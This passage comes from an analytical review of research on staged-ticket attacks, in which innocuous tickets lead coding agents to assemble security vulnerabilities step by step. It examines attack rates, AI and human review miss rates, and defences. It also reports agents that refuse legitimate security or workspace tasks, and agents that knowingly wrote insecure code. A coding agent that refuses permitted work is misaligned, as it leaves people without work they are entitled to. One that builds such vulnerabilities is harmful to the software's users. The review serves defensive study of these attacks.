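Steinberg and Gal tested whether agents would build the vulnerability for anyone who asked. They combined each series of staged tickets into a direct prompt, a single request for the whole change, and gave it to four of the agents. Sonnet 4.6 never produced vulnerable code. Opus 4.6 did in 1.9% of cases, GPT 5.4 in 9.3% and GPT 5.3 in 20.4%. The two Claude models refused in 78–89% of cases, while the GPT models mostly did the work but wrote a safe version.

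The contrast with the staged tickets is large. GPT 5.4, for example, went from 9.3% to 61.8%. The agents were evidently able to avoid these vulnerabilities, but something about the staged tickets stopped them from doing so, and it is hard to work out what.

Steinberg and Gal describe the direct prompts as ordinary engineering tickets that explain in technical terms what to build, without asking for a vulnerability or naming a class of weakness. The refusals they quote do not fit this description. In one, Opus 4.6 wrote that "the request explicitly asks me to introduce a security vulnerability". Two of the other quoted refusals also describe the prompt as a direct or deliberate request for a flaw. In their introduction, Steinberg and Gal call the prompt that Opus refused an "explicit single request".

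The prompts may have revealed more than intended. Each prompt described how the finished software should behave, and in these series the finished software is vulnerable, so an accurate description could make the harm obvious even without the word "vulnerability". Alternatively, the prompts may have been as neutral as described, and the models inferred the danger and then overstated what the user had asked for. Steinberg and Gal print only a fragment of one prompt. They list the tickets, exploit programs and reference solutions among the materials they released, but do not list the direct prompts separately.

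If the prompts were neutral, the agents recognised a dangerous design from its technical description alone but missed it when the same design was divided among three tickets. That would be strong evidence that the division itself defeats their safety training. If the prompts revealed the harm, the experiment changed two things at once, joining the tickets and telling the agent what was wrong with the result. Some of the difference would then come from the agents' well-known tendency to decline openly harmful requests. The staged success rates would still hold, but the comparison would exaggerate the effect of staging.

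A cleaner test would put the text of the three tickets into one request, word for word, so that any change in the success rate would come from joining them. Steinberg and Gal do not report such a test.

Results from other groups suggest that a single, neutrally worded request often does produce vulnerable code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents had to write a function, a file or a larger part of a project from instructions that described what the software should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded. Every agent produced working code for at least 73.6% of the tasks, but the best one, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Each agent therefore produced code that worked but failed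 the security tests on at least 48% of the tasks.

That is far above the 0–20.4% in the direct-prompt test. The two sets of tasks are not equivalent, because Wu and colleagues chose places where real developers had made mistakes and favoured hard cases. Even so, the difference is easier to explain if the direct prompts in MOSAIC-Bench alerted the agents to a problem. *Usability as a Weapon* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that plausible feature requests could make models write vulnerable code for tasks they had previously completed securely, with success rates of up to 98.1%. Those were single requests, so an attack of this general kind does not always need several tickets.

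The number of series in the direct-prompt test is also unclear. Steinberg and Gal say that it used the same series as the staged test, but none of the three rates above zero is possible with 199 series. For example, three vulnerable results out of 199 would be 1.5% and four would be 2.0%, so the rate could not be 1.9%. All three rates do fit 54 series, with 1, 5 and 11 vulnerable results, or 108 or 162 series, with two or three times as many.

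A smaller sample would not explain the overall difference, because 11 vulnerable results out of 54 gives GPT 5.3 a plausible range of about 12% to 33%, well below its staged rate of 85.9%. But the staged rates come from all 199 series, so if the subset was not typical of them, the comparison would be between different sets of tasks.

### Keeping the earlier tickets in memory

Another possible explanation is that the agents missed the danger because they saw only one ticket per session. Steinberg and Gal call this context fragmentation. To test it, they gave the agents the same three tickets in one continuous session, so the agents had the whole earlier conversation when they reached the third ticket.

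This test is better controlled than the direct-prompt one because the tickets did not change. The success rate fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT 5.3, 15.4 for Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT 5.4, but these four agents still built the vulnerability in roughly 43–63% of cases. The rates for the Gemini and Kimi agents hardly changed. If fragmentation were the whole explanation, the success rate should have dropped to around the level of the direct prompts.

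Steinberg and Gal conclude that memory closes only about half of the gap between staged tickets and direct prompts. Their published rates imply a much smaller share. For each agent, the share of the gap that memory closes is

(staged rate − staged rate with memory) / (staged rate − direct rate)

For GPT 5.3, the numerator is 22.6 points and the denominator is 85.9 − 20.4 = 65.5 points, which gives about 35%. The same calculation, which does not appear in the paper, gives these results for the four agents:

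| Agent's model | Staged rate | Direct rate | Gap, in points | Drop with memory, in points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 85.9% | 20.4% | 65.5 | 22.6 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8% | 0% | 58.8 | 15.4 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.3% | 1.9% | 51.4 | 10.4 | 20% |
| GPT 5.4 | 61.8% | 9.3% | 52.5 | 2.0 | 4% |

The median of the four shares is about 23%, and none reaches half. Uncertainty about the direct rates does not easily explain the discrepancy. For memory to close half of GPT 5.3's gap, the model's direct rate would have to be about 41%, twice the published figure. The other five agents cannot support the claim either, because Steinberg and Gal report no direct rates for them.

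The smaller drops are also uncertain. If the runs with and without memory were independent, differences of up to about ten points could arise by chance. The drops for GPT 5.3 and Sonnet 4.6 are clearly larger than that, the one for Opus 4.6 is borderline, and the one for GPT 5.4 could be chance alone.

The corrected figures strengthen the paper's argument that fragmentation is not the main explanation. They also leave more of the gap unexplained, which makes the wording of the direct prompts more important. The direct-prompt test changed the wording, the number of requests and how much the agent could see at once, whereas the memory test changed only what the agent could remember. The remaining 65–96% of the gap must come from things the memory test did not change.

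Separate sessions also made little difference to GPT-5.4 in Isak and Dressman's experiment, but there the attacks kept failing under every kind of delivery, while in MOSAIC-Bench they kept succeeding. Isak and Dressman suggest that GPT-5.4 may balance capability and safety differently on the two goals they tested.

Steinberg and Gal report only two refusals "across all staged runs". If that count includes the runs in which agents had memory, seeing the earlier tickets did not make the agents suspicious enough to refuse, and the additional secure results in those runs came from agents writing safer code.

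### Does splitting a task make the code less secure anyway?

Agents may write worse code whenever a task arrives in stages, even if nobody is trying to deceive them, and neither of these tests covers that possibility. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, studied this in 32 models with no attacker. They turned each of 792 coding requests into conversations of three instructions with the same end goal, and ran the same tests on the final code. Even for the leading models, the share of code that was both correct and secure fell by 20–27%. Longer conversations alone did not explain the fall.

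Most of that loss was in correctness. When the instructions added functions one at a time, the share of Claude Opus 4's programs that were correct and secure fell from 51.9% to 30.8%, while the share that were correct but insecure rose only from 12.7% to 14.7%. The rest of the programs failed their ordinary tests, and MOSAIC-Bench would not count a program that cannot run as a successful attack.

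Among the programs that did work, however, the insecure share rose from about 20% to 32%. An increase of about 12 points would account for only a modest part of the 51–66 point gaps in MOSAIC-Bench. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models are different. Still, it suggests that some of the vulnerabilities Steinberg and Gal attribute to a failure of safety training may come from ordinary mistakes over several steps. An experiment could measure this by splitting harmless tasks for the same applications into three tickets and counting the accidental vulnerabilities.

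The reverse is also possible. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that agents fail less often on the parts of a split task because the parts are simpler than the whole. This probably matters less for the direct prompts in MOSAIC-Bench, because agents mostly refused those or wrote a safe version, and did not seem to find the work too hard.

### Why agents do not stop when they could see the danger

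Steinberg and Gal argue that the agents did not refuse because the tickets contained no harmful request. This is convincing, and the DecompBench results support it, but it does not fully explain why the agents also failed to harden the code, which they could have done without suspecting anybody. The result was secure in 583 cases and insecure in 1,162, even though models of the same kind can often recognise such flaws. For instance, AI reviewers that saw the complete change caught most of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark.

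Agents tend to follow the code they find in a project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, using tasks with no malicious author. They took real C and C++ projects, removed code where a memory error had once occurred, and asked agents to write the missing part. Each task came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91.0% to 42.0%.

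When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents found the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain their choices, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the code. Models do not always explain their own behaviour accurately, but this explanation is consistent with the experiment, in which changing the other code changed the result.

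The effect was much weaker when an agent wrote a new web application next to existing ones that it did not need to use. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new ones that were correct and secure by only 3.4 points, compared with having no existing applications. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents copy more when their task depends on the existing code. The third of three staged tickets depends on the earlier work, so the stronger effect may be more relevant here. In MOSAIC-Bench, however, the software is still secure after two tickets, so the agent has no finished flaw to copy. It builds on parts that are safe until the last change connects them, a situation that Sun and colleagues did not test.

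*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined "vibe coding", in which a user describes the software and leaves nearly all the design and programming to an agent. Some agents explicitly recognised a risk and produced insecure code anyway. Many treated security review as the responsibility of the user, who often had little technical knowledge. Detailed, professional-sounding instructions could make the code less secure, because agents sometimes followed an insecure specification too literally.

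In a ticket attack, the user who requested the work may be the attacker. If so, an agent that completes the work and warns only that user has warned someone who already knows about the vulnerability. Steinberg and Gal do not report how often the agents in MOSAIC-Bench gave such warnings, so it is unclear how many of the 1,162 vulnerable results came from agents that had noticed a problem.

### Older models and missing replications

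Newer models have superseded all nine that MOSAIC-Bench tested. The paper's current version dates from September 29, 2026, but Wu and colleagues tested newer models in October (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3), and Sun and colleagues included others in November (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra). No independent group appears to have repeated the staged-ticket experiment on either the original models or newer ones.

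The original results do not support a reliable forecast of how future models will behave. Steinberg and Gal found that the ranking of the nine models did not follow their size or release date. GPT 5.4 built the vulnerability much less often than GPT 5.3, but one pair of models is weak evidence that agents are improving. A more capable model might notice a dangerous combination more often, but it might also carry out the tickets more faithfully.

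Newer models still have the weaknesses that could make staged tickets work. All five models that Sun and colleagues tested on the C and C++ projects, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when similar code in the project was insecure, and the smallest drop was 25.0 points. The low scores that Wu and colleagues reported also come from recent models. These results make it unlikely that the problem has disappeared, but neither study involved a malicious ticket author, so they cannot show whether agents now build the vulnerability closer to 20% or 80% of the time.

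Repeating the experiment should be fairly easy, because Steinberg and Gal released the tickets, the exploit programs and the software for running the tests. But developers may train later models on public data like this, deliberately or by accident, and a model that has seen these tickets could do better on them without being any safer with new ones.

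## Can code review catch the result?

AI reviewers catch most of the vulnerabilities in MOSAIC-Bench when they see all three changes together. When Steinberg and Gal asked ten AI reviewers for an ordinary review, the reviewers approved an average of 24.8% of the cumulative diffs that contained a working vulnerability. Reviewers told to look for an exploit missed fewer. Neither result covers teams that review each pull request separately, as many do, or human reviewers with too much code to read.

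### Ordinary reviews by AI

Each reviewer received the cumulative diff of a finished series and instructions to act as a senior engineer, judge the quality and correctness of the code, and approve or decline it. The miss rate, the share of vulnerable diffs that the reviewer approved, ranged from 9.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 38.2% for a version of Grok 4.20. The paper's text gives an average of 24.8%. One table prints 25.8%, but its ten rows average 24.7%.

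When reviewers could also search the whole codebase, the average miss rate fell to 16.4%. The rates for the Claude and GPT reviewers fell by about 10 to 15 percentage points, while GLM-5's fell by two and Gemini 3 Flash's did not change.

These miss rates may be too low, because Steinberg and Gal scored only the reviewer's verdict. A reviewer that rejected a diff over missing tests, without noticing the vulnerability, would get the same credit as one that found it. The coding agent would then add the tests and resubmit the change with the vulnerability still in it.

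The selection of the series could have the opposite effect. The paper lists a verdict from a panel of AI reviewers among the checks for keeping a series, and says the researchers curated the series against reviewers with ordinary instructions. But an appendix says reviewers' results did not affect the selection. If they did, the benchmark would contain more series that ordinary reviewers tend to approve, and 24.8% would be too high for other staged tickets.

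### Telling the reviewer to look for an exploit

Steinberg and Gal also had five reviewers act as penetration testers, the specialists whom companies hire to attack their own systems. The instructions told the reviewer to list what had changed, try to write a working attack, and decline the diff only if it succeeded. The reviewer also had to name the type of weakness. Miss rates fell for all five:

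| Reviewer | Ordinary review of the diff | Ordinary review with the whole codebase | Exploit-seeking review of the diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT 5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |

Gemma-4-E4B, a small model that anyone can download and run, improved the most. It is not one of the ten reviewers behind the 24.8% average. In an ordinary review it missed more than half of the vulnerabilities, and access to the codebase made it worse, possibly because the extra material made it focus less on the diff. When instructed to look for an exploit, it caught 88.4% and cost about a tenth of a cent per review, compared with 18 to 20 cents for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.3.

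Steinberg and Gal conclude that a reviewer's instructions matter more than its access to the codebase, and that both matter more than the size of the model. GPT 5.4 is an exception, because it missed fewer vulnerabilities in an ordinary review with the whole codebase than in an exploit-seeking review of the diff. The paper does not report a test of an exploit-seeking review with the whole codebase.

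Reviewers from different developers missed different things, so combining them helps. One pairing caught all 199 vulnerabilities, but the researchers identified it using the same series they scored it on, so it may not catch every vulnerability in new series.

The improvement from exploit-seeking instructions may also not hold against an attacker who adapts. Nobody chose or rewrote these tickets to get past an exploit-seeking reviewer. The comparison changes only the instructions and keeps the code fixed, so it is good evidence that the instructions caused the improvement on this code. A ticket author who knew how the team reviewed changes could choose different tickets, and Steinberg and Gal say that measuring this would take a separate study.

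### What a static analyser found

Many teams also run a static analyser, a program that checks code without executing it. Steinberg and Gal ran Semgrep with its standard public rules on the finished software from each series, and it flagged 87 of the 199 (43.7%).

Even this figure probably overstates how often Semgrep detected the planted vulnerability. A series counted as detected if Semgrep gave at least one security warning, even if the warning concerned something else. The paper also does not mention excluding warnings that the application triggered before the three changes. A developer who investigated an unrelated warning could fix it and leave the vulnerability in place.

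Static analysers also raise many false or irrelevant warnings. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) checked two analysers against known answers and found that only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's were right. Using several analysers together finds more vulnerabilities, but *SeRe* (2026), a paper on security-related code review, reports that Charoenwet and colleagues found 76% of the warnings from such a combination to be irrelevant.

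### Three changes together or one at a time

The AI reviewers in MOSAIC-Bench had an advantage over ordinary reviewers because they saw the cumulative diff, which contained every part of the vulnerability. A team that reviews each pull request separately has nothing to catch until the third, and that diff shows only the last part. Steinberg and Gal do not report how often reviewers approve the third diff by itself, but the miss rate would probably be higher than 24.8%.

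A reviewer who can search the codebase could find some of the context that a single diff leaves out, because earlier parts of the harmful software are already there. But a short diff that does what its ticket requests may not give the reviewer a reason to look.

Reviewing related changes together would bring a team closer to the conditions of the experiment, but the researchers knew which three tickets belonged together. A real team would have to work that out from a backlog where other people's tickets may separate the three, and the attacker has no reason to link them.

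The reviewers also seem to have judged a single version of each series instead of the code that the nine agents wrote. Every published miss rate corresponds to a whole number out of 199 (24.6% is 49, for example), but no agent built all 199 vulnerabilities. That single version was probably the reference solution that the researchers used to check each exploit. An agent's version of the same feature might make the vulnerability easier or harder to see.

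### How many vulnerabilities would be built and approved?

A staged-ticket attack has to get past both the agent and the reviewer. A rough estimate of how often it would do so is

share built and approved = attack success rate × miss rate

The agents built the vulnerability in 53.3–85.9% of attempts, and ordinary review missed it 24.8% of the time on average. At these rates, roughly 13% (0.533 × 0.248) to 21% (0.859 × 0.248) of attempts would end in vulnerable code that an AI reviewer had approved.

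Multiplying the rates assumes that the reviewer is as likely to miss vulnerabilities that the agent builds as those it doesn't. This may be wrong. If the agent and the reviewer have similar weaknesses, the vulnerabilities that the agent builds would be the ones that the reviewer overlooks. For GPT 5.3, which built 85.9% of the vulnerabilities, the share both built and missed could be anywhere from 10.7% to 24.8%. For Opus 4.6, which built 53.3%, it could be between zero and 24.8%. Steinberg and Gal tested agents and reviewers on the same series but do not report how many vulnerabilities were both built and missed.

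The estimate also assumes that one AI reviewer is the only check, that it sees all three changes together, that its miss rate is the same for the agent's code as for the fixed version, and that the attacker gives up after a rejection. It applies only to series like those in the benchmark, which the researchers selected because they work.

Instructing reviewers to look for exploits would lower the estimate considerably. About 1.6–2.6% of the series would be built and approved at Sonnet 4.6's miss rate of 3.0%, and about 9–15% at GPT 5.4's rate of 17.6%.

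### How many alarms would be real?

Miss rates mean little without false-alarm rates, because a reviewer that declined every change would miss nothing. Steinberg and Gal measured false alarms only for the exploit-seeking version of Gemma. They gave it 608 randomly chosen pull requests that eight popular open-source projects had merged in 2025, and the model declined 28 (4.6%). Allowing for chance, the true rate for these projects is probably between 3.2% and 6.6%. The observed rate ranged from zero in two projects to 12.0% in another.

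The researchers treated all 28 as false alarms because maintainers had merged the changes and no problem had appeared since. Some of the changes could contain unnoticed vulnerabilities, in which case the true false-alarm rate is lower. The sample also excluded pull requests from automated accounts, so the rate for agents' code could differ.

Malicious changes are presumably rare, so even a false-alarm rate of 4.6% could mean that most alarms are false. The share of alarms that are real depends on the share of changes that are malicious (p), the detection rate (d) and the false-alarm rate (f).

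share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If one change in 10,000 were malicious (an illustrative figure), Gemma would have an 88.4% chance of catching it and would raise about 460 false alarms on the other 9,999. Only about one alarm in 520 would be real. A team that merged 1,000 harmless pull requests would get about 46 false alarms, and developers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop taking the alarms seriously.

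The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common malicious changes are. If a company already suspects a ticket author and checks only the changes that person requested, one in 100 might be malicious. About one alarm in six would then be real, leaving few enough false alarms for a person to investigate every alarm.

This calculation combines two rates measured on different units. Gemma's 88.4% detection rate is for whole series, with three changes in one diff, while its false-alarm rate is for single pull requests. A team that reviewed pull requests one at a time could expect a false-alarm rate of about 4.6%, but its detection rate would probably be below 88.4%. A team that reviewed three at a time would be closer to the tested detection rate, but a larger diff creates more chances for a false alarm. If each of three harmless changes had an independent 4.6% chance of causing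 a false alarm, about 13% of the groups would cause at least one.

The calculation also leaves out accidental vulnerabilities, which coding agents often introduce. Flagging one is a false alarm about an attack, but it is still useful to the team. The reviewer may therefore be worth running even if it never catches an attacker.

### How well do people find security flaws?

Steinberg and Gal did not test human reviewers on the code. In other experiments, many developers reviewing code missed simpler flaws that were each contained entirely in a single change.

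Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines with one planted vulnerability. The researchers did not mention security at first, and 80 participants missed the vulnerability. They then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Twenty found it and 60 still did not. When the code showed a familiar, textbook attack pattern, 65% found the flaw at the first attempt, compared with 21% for a flaw of the same general type without such a pattern.

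A second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), divided 150 participants into groups and gave them different instructions for reviewing the same change, which had two planted flaws. Of the 33 people who received no security instructions, one (3%) found the first flaw and seven (21%) found the second. Among those told to focus on security, about 46% found the first and 61% the second. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the change, did not help further.

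The paper reports that security instructions made participants eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of flaws found, counting both flaws together, rose from about 12% to 54%, which is four and a half times as high. Several participants without security instructions said they had focused on other things, such as the structure of the code. Others lacked the knowledge to find the flaw, and three said that finding it was not their responsibility.

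Instructions to look for security problems helped both people and AI reviewers. Their miss rates are not comparable because the flaws were different. Both human experiments showed the reviewer the whole flaw in one diff, so they are not evidence that people would do better with staged tickets. However, the participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and a developer who knows the product might notice more.

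Reviewers on real projects also seem to pay little attention to security. *SeRe* summarises research in which only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned security. A study of 3,126 open-source projects found that those with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference. A second approval may therefore add little if neither reviewer reads the code closely.

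More recently, Sakib and colleagues found that review also missed problems in projects that use coding agents: human and automated review together failed to catch 81.1% of genuine leaked credentials before the code was merged. A leaked password is visible in a single diff, unlike a vulnerability from staged tickets. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 observed sessions of programming with AI assistants, in which only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed a missing check without help, and the other asked the AI whether anything else was wrong. These participants were directing the AI themselves, so the study is weaker evidence about colleagues who review the finished change.

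### Are reviewers stricter with code from AI?

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written pull requests than human-written ones. The share who would block a change if they still had doubts was 19.4% for human work and 43.9% for AI work.

People's survey answers may differ from what they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code. Whether the code was labeled as written by a human or an AI had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect code when it was more complex.

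Extra caution about AI might not help much in a ticket attack. When survey respondents judged AI-written changes, they gave less weight to the author's track record and more to the prompter's expertise and whether the change was small. A trusted engineer who writes staged tickets is an experienced prompter, and the tickets produce a series of small changes.

### More code for each reviewer

The experiments gave each participant one change to review, but working developers have a queue of changes, and coding agents are making it longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers, and 77.8% reported that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common in their projects, while 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

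He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company got close to that goal after ten months, and its review process changed along the way:

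| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before and approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully before approving them, but they had less time to do so.

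This is a single company that adopted AI with unusual enthusiasm, so it may be an extreme case. But a much larger survey had similar results. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and interviewed 24 others. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted programming, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. 47% said their reviews fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before, and 19% said less often.

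Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The tools may still help, since people who are already overloaded may be more likely to turn to AI.

Newman and colleagues also found that 71% of respondents had shifted their attention towards higher-level matters, such as a change's design and intent, and that 56% now put more effort into checking that it addresses the right problem. This makes sense if AI catches the small errors, but comparing a change with its ticket does not help when the attacker wrote the ticket.

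The company that He and colleagues studied saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would not reveal a planted vulnerability, because a team has no reason to reverse a working feature until somebody discovers the flaw.

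## What can AI developers and software teams do before review?

Before a reviewer sees the code, the coding agent could refuse a malicious ticket or implement it safely, a monitor could detect a pattern across several requests, and the team could control whose tickets reach the agent. Refusal is the weakest of these defences against staged tickets, because an ordinary ticket contains almost no evidence of its author's intentions.

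### What one ticket reveals about its author

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. The odds here are the chance that the author is malicious divided by the chance that the author is honest.

odds after reading the ticket = odds before × (probability that a malicious author would write it / probability that an honest author would write it)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much the ticket reveals. If malicious and honest authors are equally likely to write the ticket, the ratio is 1 and reading the ticket doesn't change the odds. A more capable agent would do no better, because the ticket doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

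Suppose one ticket author in 10,000 is malicious (an illustrative figure), and that 2% of malicious authors and 2% of honest authors would request a particular date format change. Among a million authors, two malicious ones and 19,998 honest ones would write that ticket. The chance that its author is malicious is still one in 10,000, so an agent that refused the ticket would turn away 9,999 honest authors for every attacker.

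Real tickets do not always fit this premise. Several tickets together can be informative even if each has a ratio of 1. If one malicious author in 100 would request a particular combination of three changes, but only one honest author in 10,000 would, the ratio for the combination is 100. The chance that the author is malicious then rises from 0.01% to about 1%. The extra information comes entirely from the combination, because if both kinds of author chose each ticket independently, the combined ratio would be 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

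The author's record also matters because it changes the starting probability. If the security team has just learned that someone stole the author's password, that probability might be one in ten, and an ordinary ticket would not change it. The team may know this, but a coding agent rarely does.

A ticket is also stronger evidence of malice if it asks for a design with no apparent product reason, since honest authors seldom do that. If malicious authors are 1,000 times as likely as honest ones to make such a request, the chance that the author is malicious rises to about 9%. Ten out of eleven such authors would still be honest, so the agent would have good reason to question the design but little reason to accuse anyone.

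### Safe code without a judgement of intent

An agent can harden code if it recognises that the code would be unsafe, even when it has no reason to suspect the ticket's purpose and so no grounds to refuse an ordinary ticket. For example, it can add a missing permission check without knowing whether the author forgot it or left it out deliberately. An honest author still gets a working feature, and the check also protects against accidental vulnerabilities, so hardening can be worthwhile even for a team that never encounters an attacker.

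*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious-code prompts, distinguishes tests of whether a model declines harmful requests from tests of whether its code for ordinary requests contains exploitable flaws. Many benchmarks described as measuring "code security" test only for such flaws. They are more relevant to staged tickets than refusal tests are, because staged tickets look like ordinary requests.

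Hardening the code is more difficult when the ticket author explicitly requests unsafe behaviour, because a safe version would not meet the request. The agent has to depart from the ticket or report the conflict. Because the ticket author may be the attacker, the agent should put any warning in the pull request, where the reviewer can read it.

The rules that AI companies publish for their models also cover requests whose purpose is unstated. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should refuse to give tips on shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to watch for, even though a thief could ask the same question. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the best response to all of them. Claude may refuse a very dangerous task even if only one sender in a million would misuse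 it, and may do a low-risk task even if most senders mean harm. It should also generally follow a business's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one, but it should give less benefit of the doubt to more harmful instructions.

Both sets of rules favour doing the work in an ordinary ticket, and neither prevents the agent from doing it safely.

### How secure is agents' code by default?

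Coding agents do not reliably write secure code. In Wu and colleagues' Last Secure Code Benchmark, the best agent wrote working, secure code for only about a quarter of the tasks. The benchmark tests each of its 150 vulnerabilities with three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The best agent succeeded on all three for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities, so a secure result on one task is weak evidence that the agent understood the danger.

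The agents did best when protection depended on a local check, such as whether data fits in the memory set aside for it, and worst when it depended on a policy that the instructions left out, such as who may see certain information. A team can therefore help by writing its rules on access and data where the agent will read them.

Wu and colleagues also tested a one-sentence reminder to make the code secure as well as functional. They added it to every task for four of the agents:

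| Agent's model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder | Change in share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

For three of the four agents, the reminder greatly increased the share of secure code and had little effect on whether the code worked. A team could put a similar reminder in the agent's standing instructions, which a product manager who only writes tickets would not control. But even with the reminder, every agent failed on more than half of the tasks. The reminder may also help less when the ticket itself recommends an insecure design, since a similar one helped only a little in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

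Giving an agent more time may not help either. For each model, secure solutions usually took about as many steps as insecure ones. A second model could be more useful, because the six agents succeeded on different tasks. For 44.0% of the tasks, at least one agent wrote working, secure code, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, found similarly low rates with a different design. They located the change in which a human developer had introduced a vulnerability, restored the project to the version just before it, and asked an agent to build the same feature. The instructions did not mention security. The 105 tasks came from 41 C and C++ projects, and the original changes averaged 42.5 lines. A solution had to pass the project's own tests, withstand an attack on the original vulnerability and trigger no new warnings from Semgrep.

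The best combination, SWE-agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 23.8%, so about half of its working solutions failed the security checks. Chen and colleagues examined a sample of the Semgrep warnings by hand and found that about half were false alarms. The false alarms had little effect on the results, because only 4.9% of all solutions failed on a Semgrep warning alone.

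The benchmark cannot show that agents are less careful than people, because every task is one where a person made a mistake. It also covers only memory-related flaws, and the models tested date from 2025. But together with the newer results from Wu and colleagues, it shows that agents often reproduce a flaw even when nobody is trying to make them.

### The cost of too much suspicion

An agent that looks for malice can obstruct honest work, particularly on security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a student competition in which teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three AI models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them on average. They refused 43.8% of requests for help securing a system.

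The wording of the request had a large effect on refusals. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Stating that the work was authorised was counterproductive. The models refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement and 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers removed the statement from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

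Newer models may behave differently, but the results show a danger in judging tickets by their vocabulary, because an honest ticket about fixing a vulnerability has to mention it, while a staged ticket avoids the subject. Requiring ticket authors to state a purpose would not solve this, because an attacker can write a convincing business reason as easily as anyone else.

Suspicion can also interfere with work unrelated to security. According to *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook files in its own workspace for untrusted code that needed a malware check. It then refused to edit them and could make no progress. The researchers had to add a note to every agent's instructions explaining that the files were the agent's own.

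Coding agents usually refuse little ordinary work, even when developers add security instructions to their prompts. *SkillShield* (2026) tested six models with such instructions on 731 harmless programming tasks and counted refusals on safety grounds. In 32 of 36 configurations, the model refused at most 0.68% of the tasks, but one configuration of a Qwen3 model refused 16.3%. The same model refused 0.27% with a different style of security instructions.

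The safer style usually named specific command patterns that do not occur in ordinary tasks. The other style used broad warning signs drawn from past failures, which harmless tasks can also have. A sign that honest requests often share is weak evidence of harm, so acting on it mainly affects honest users. These tests measured only whether agents initially refused, so they do not show whether the instructions made agents worse at the work they accepted.

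### Monitoring several requests together

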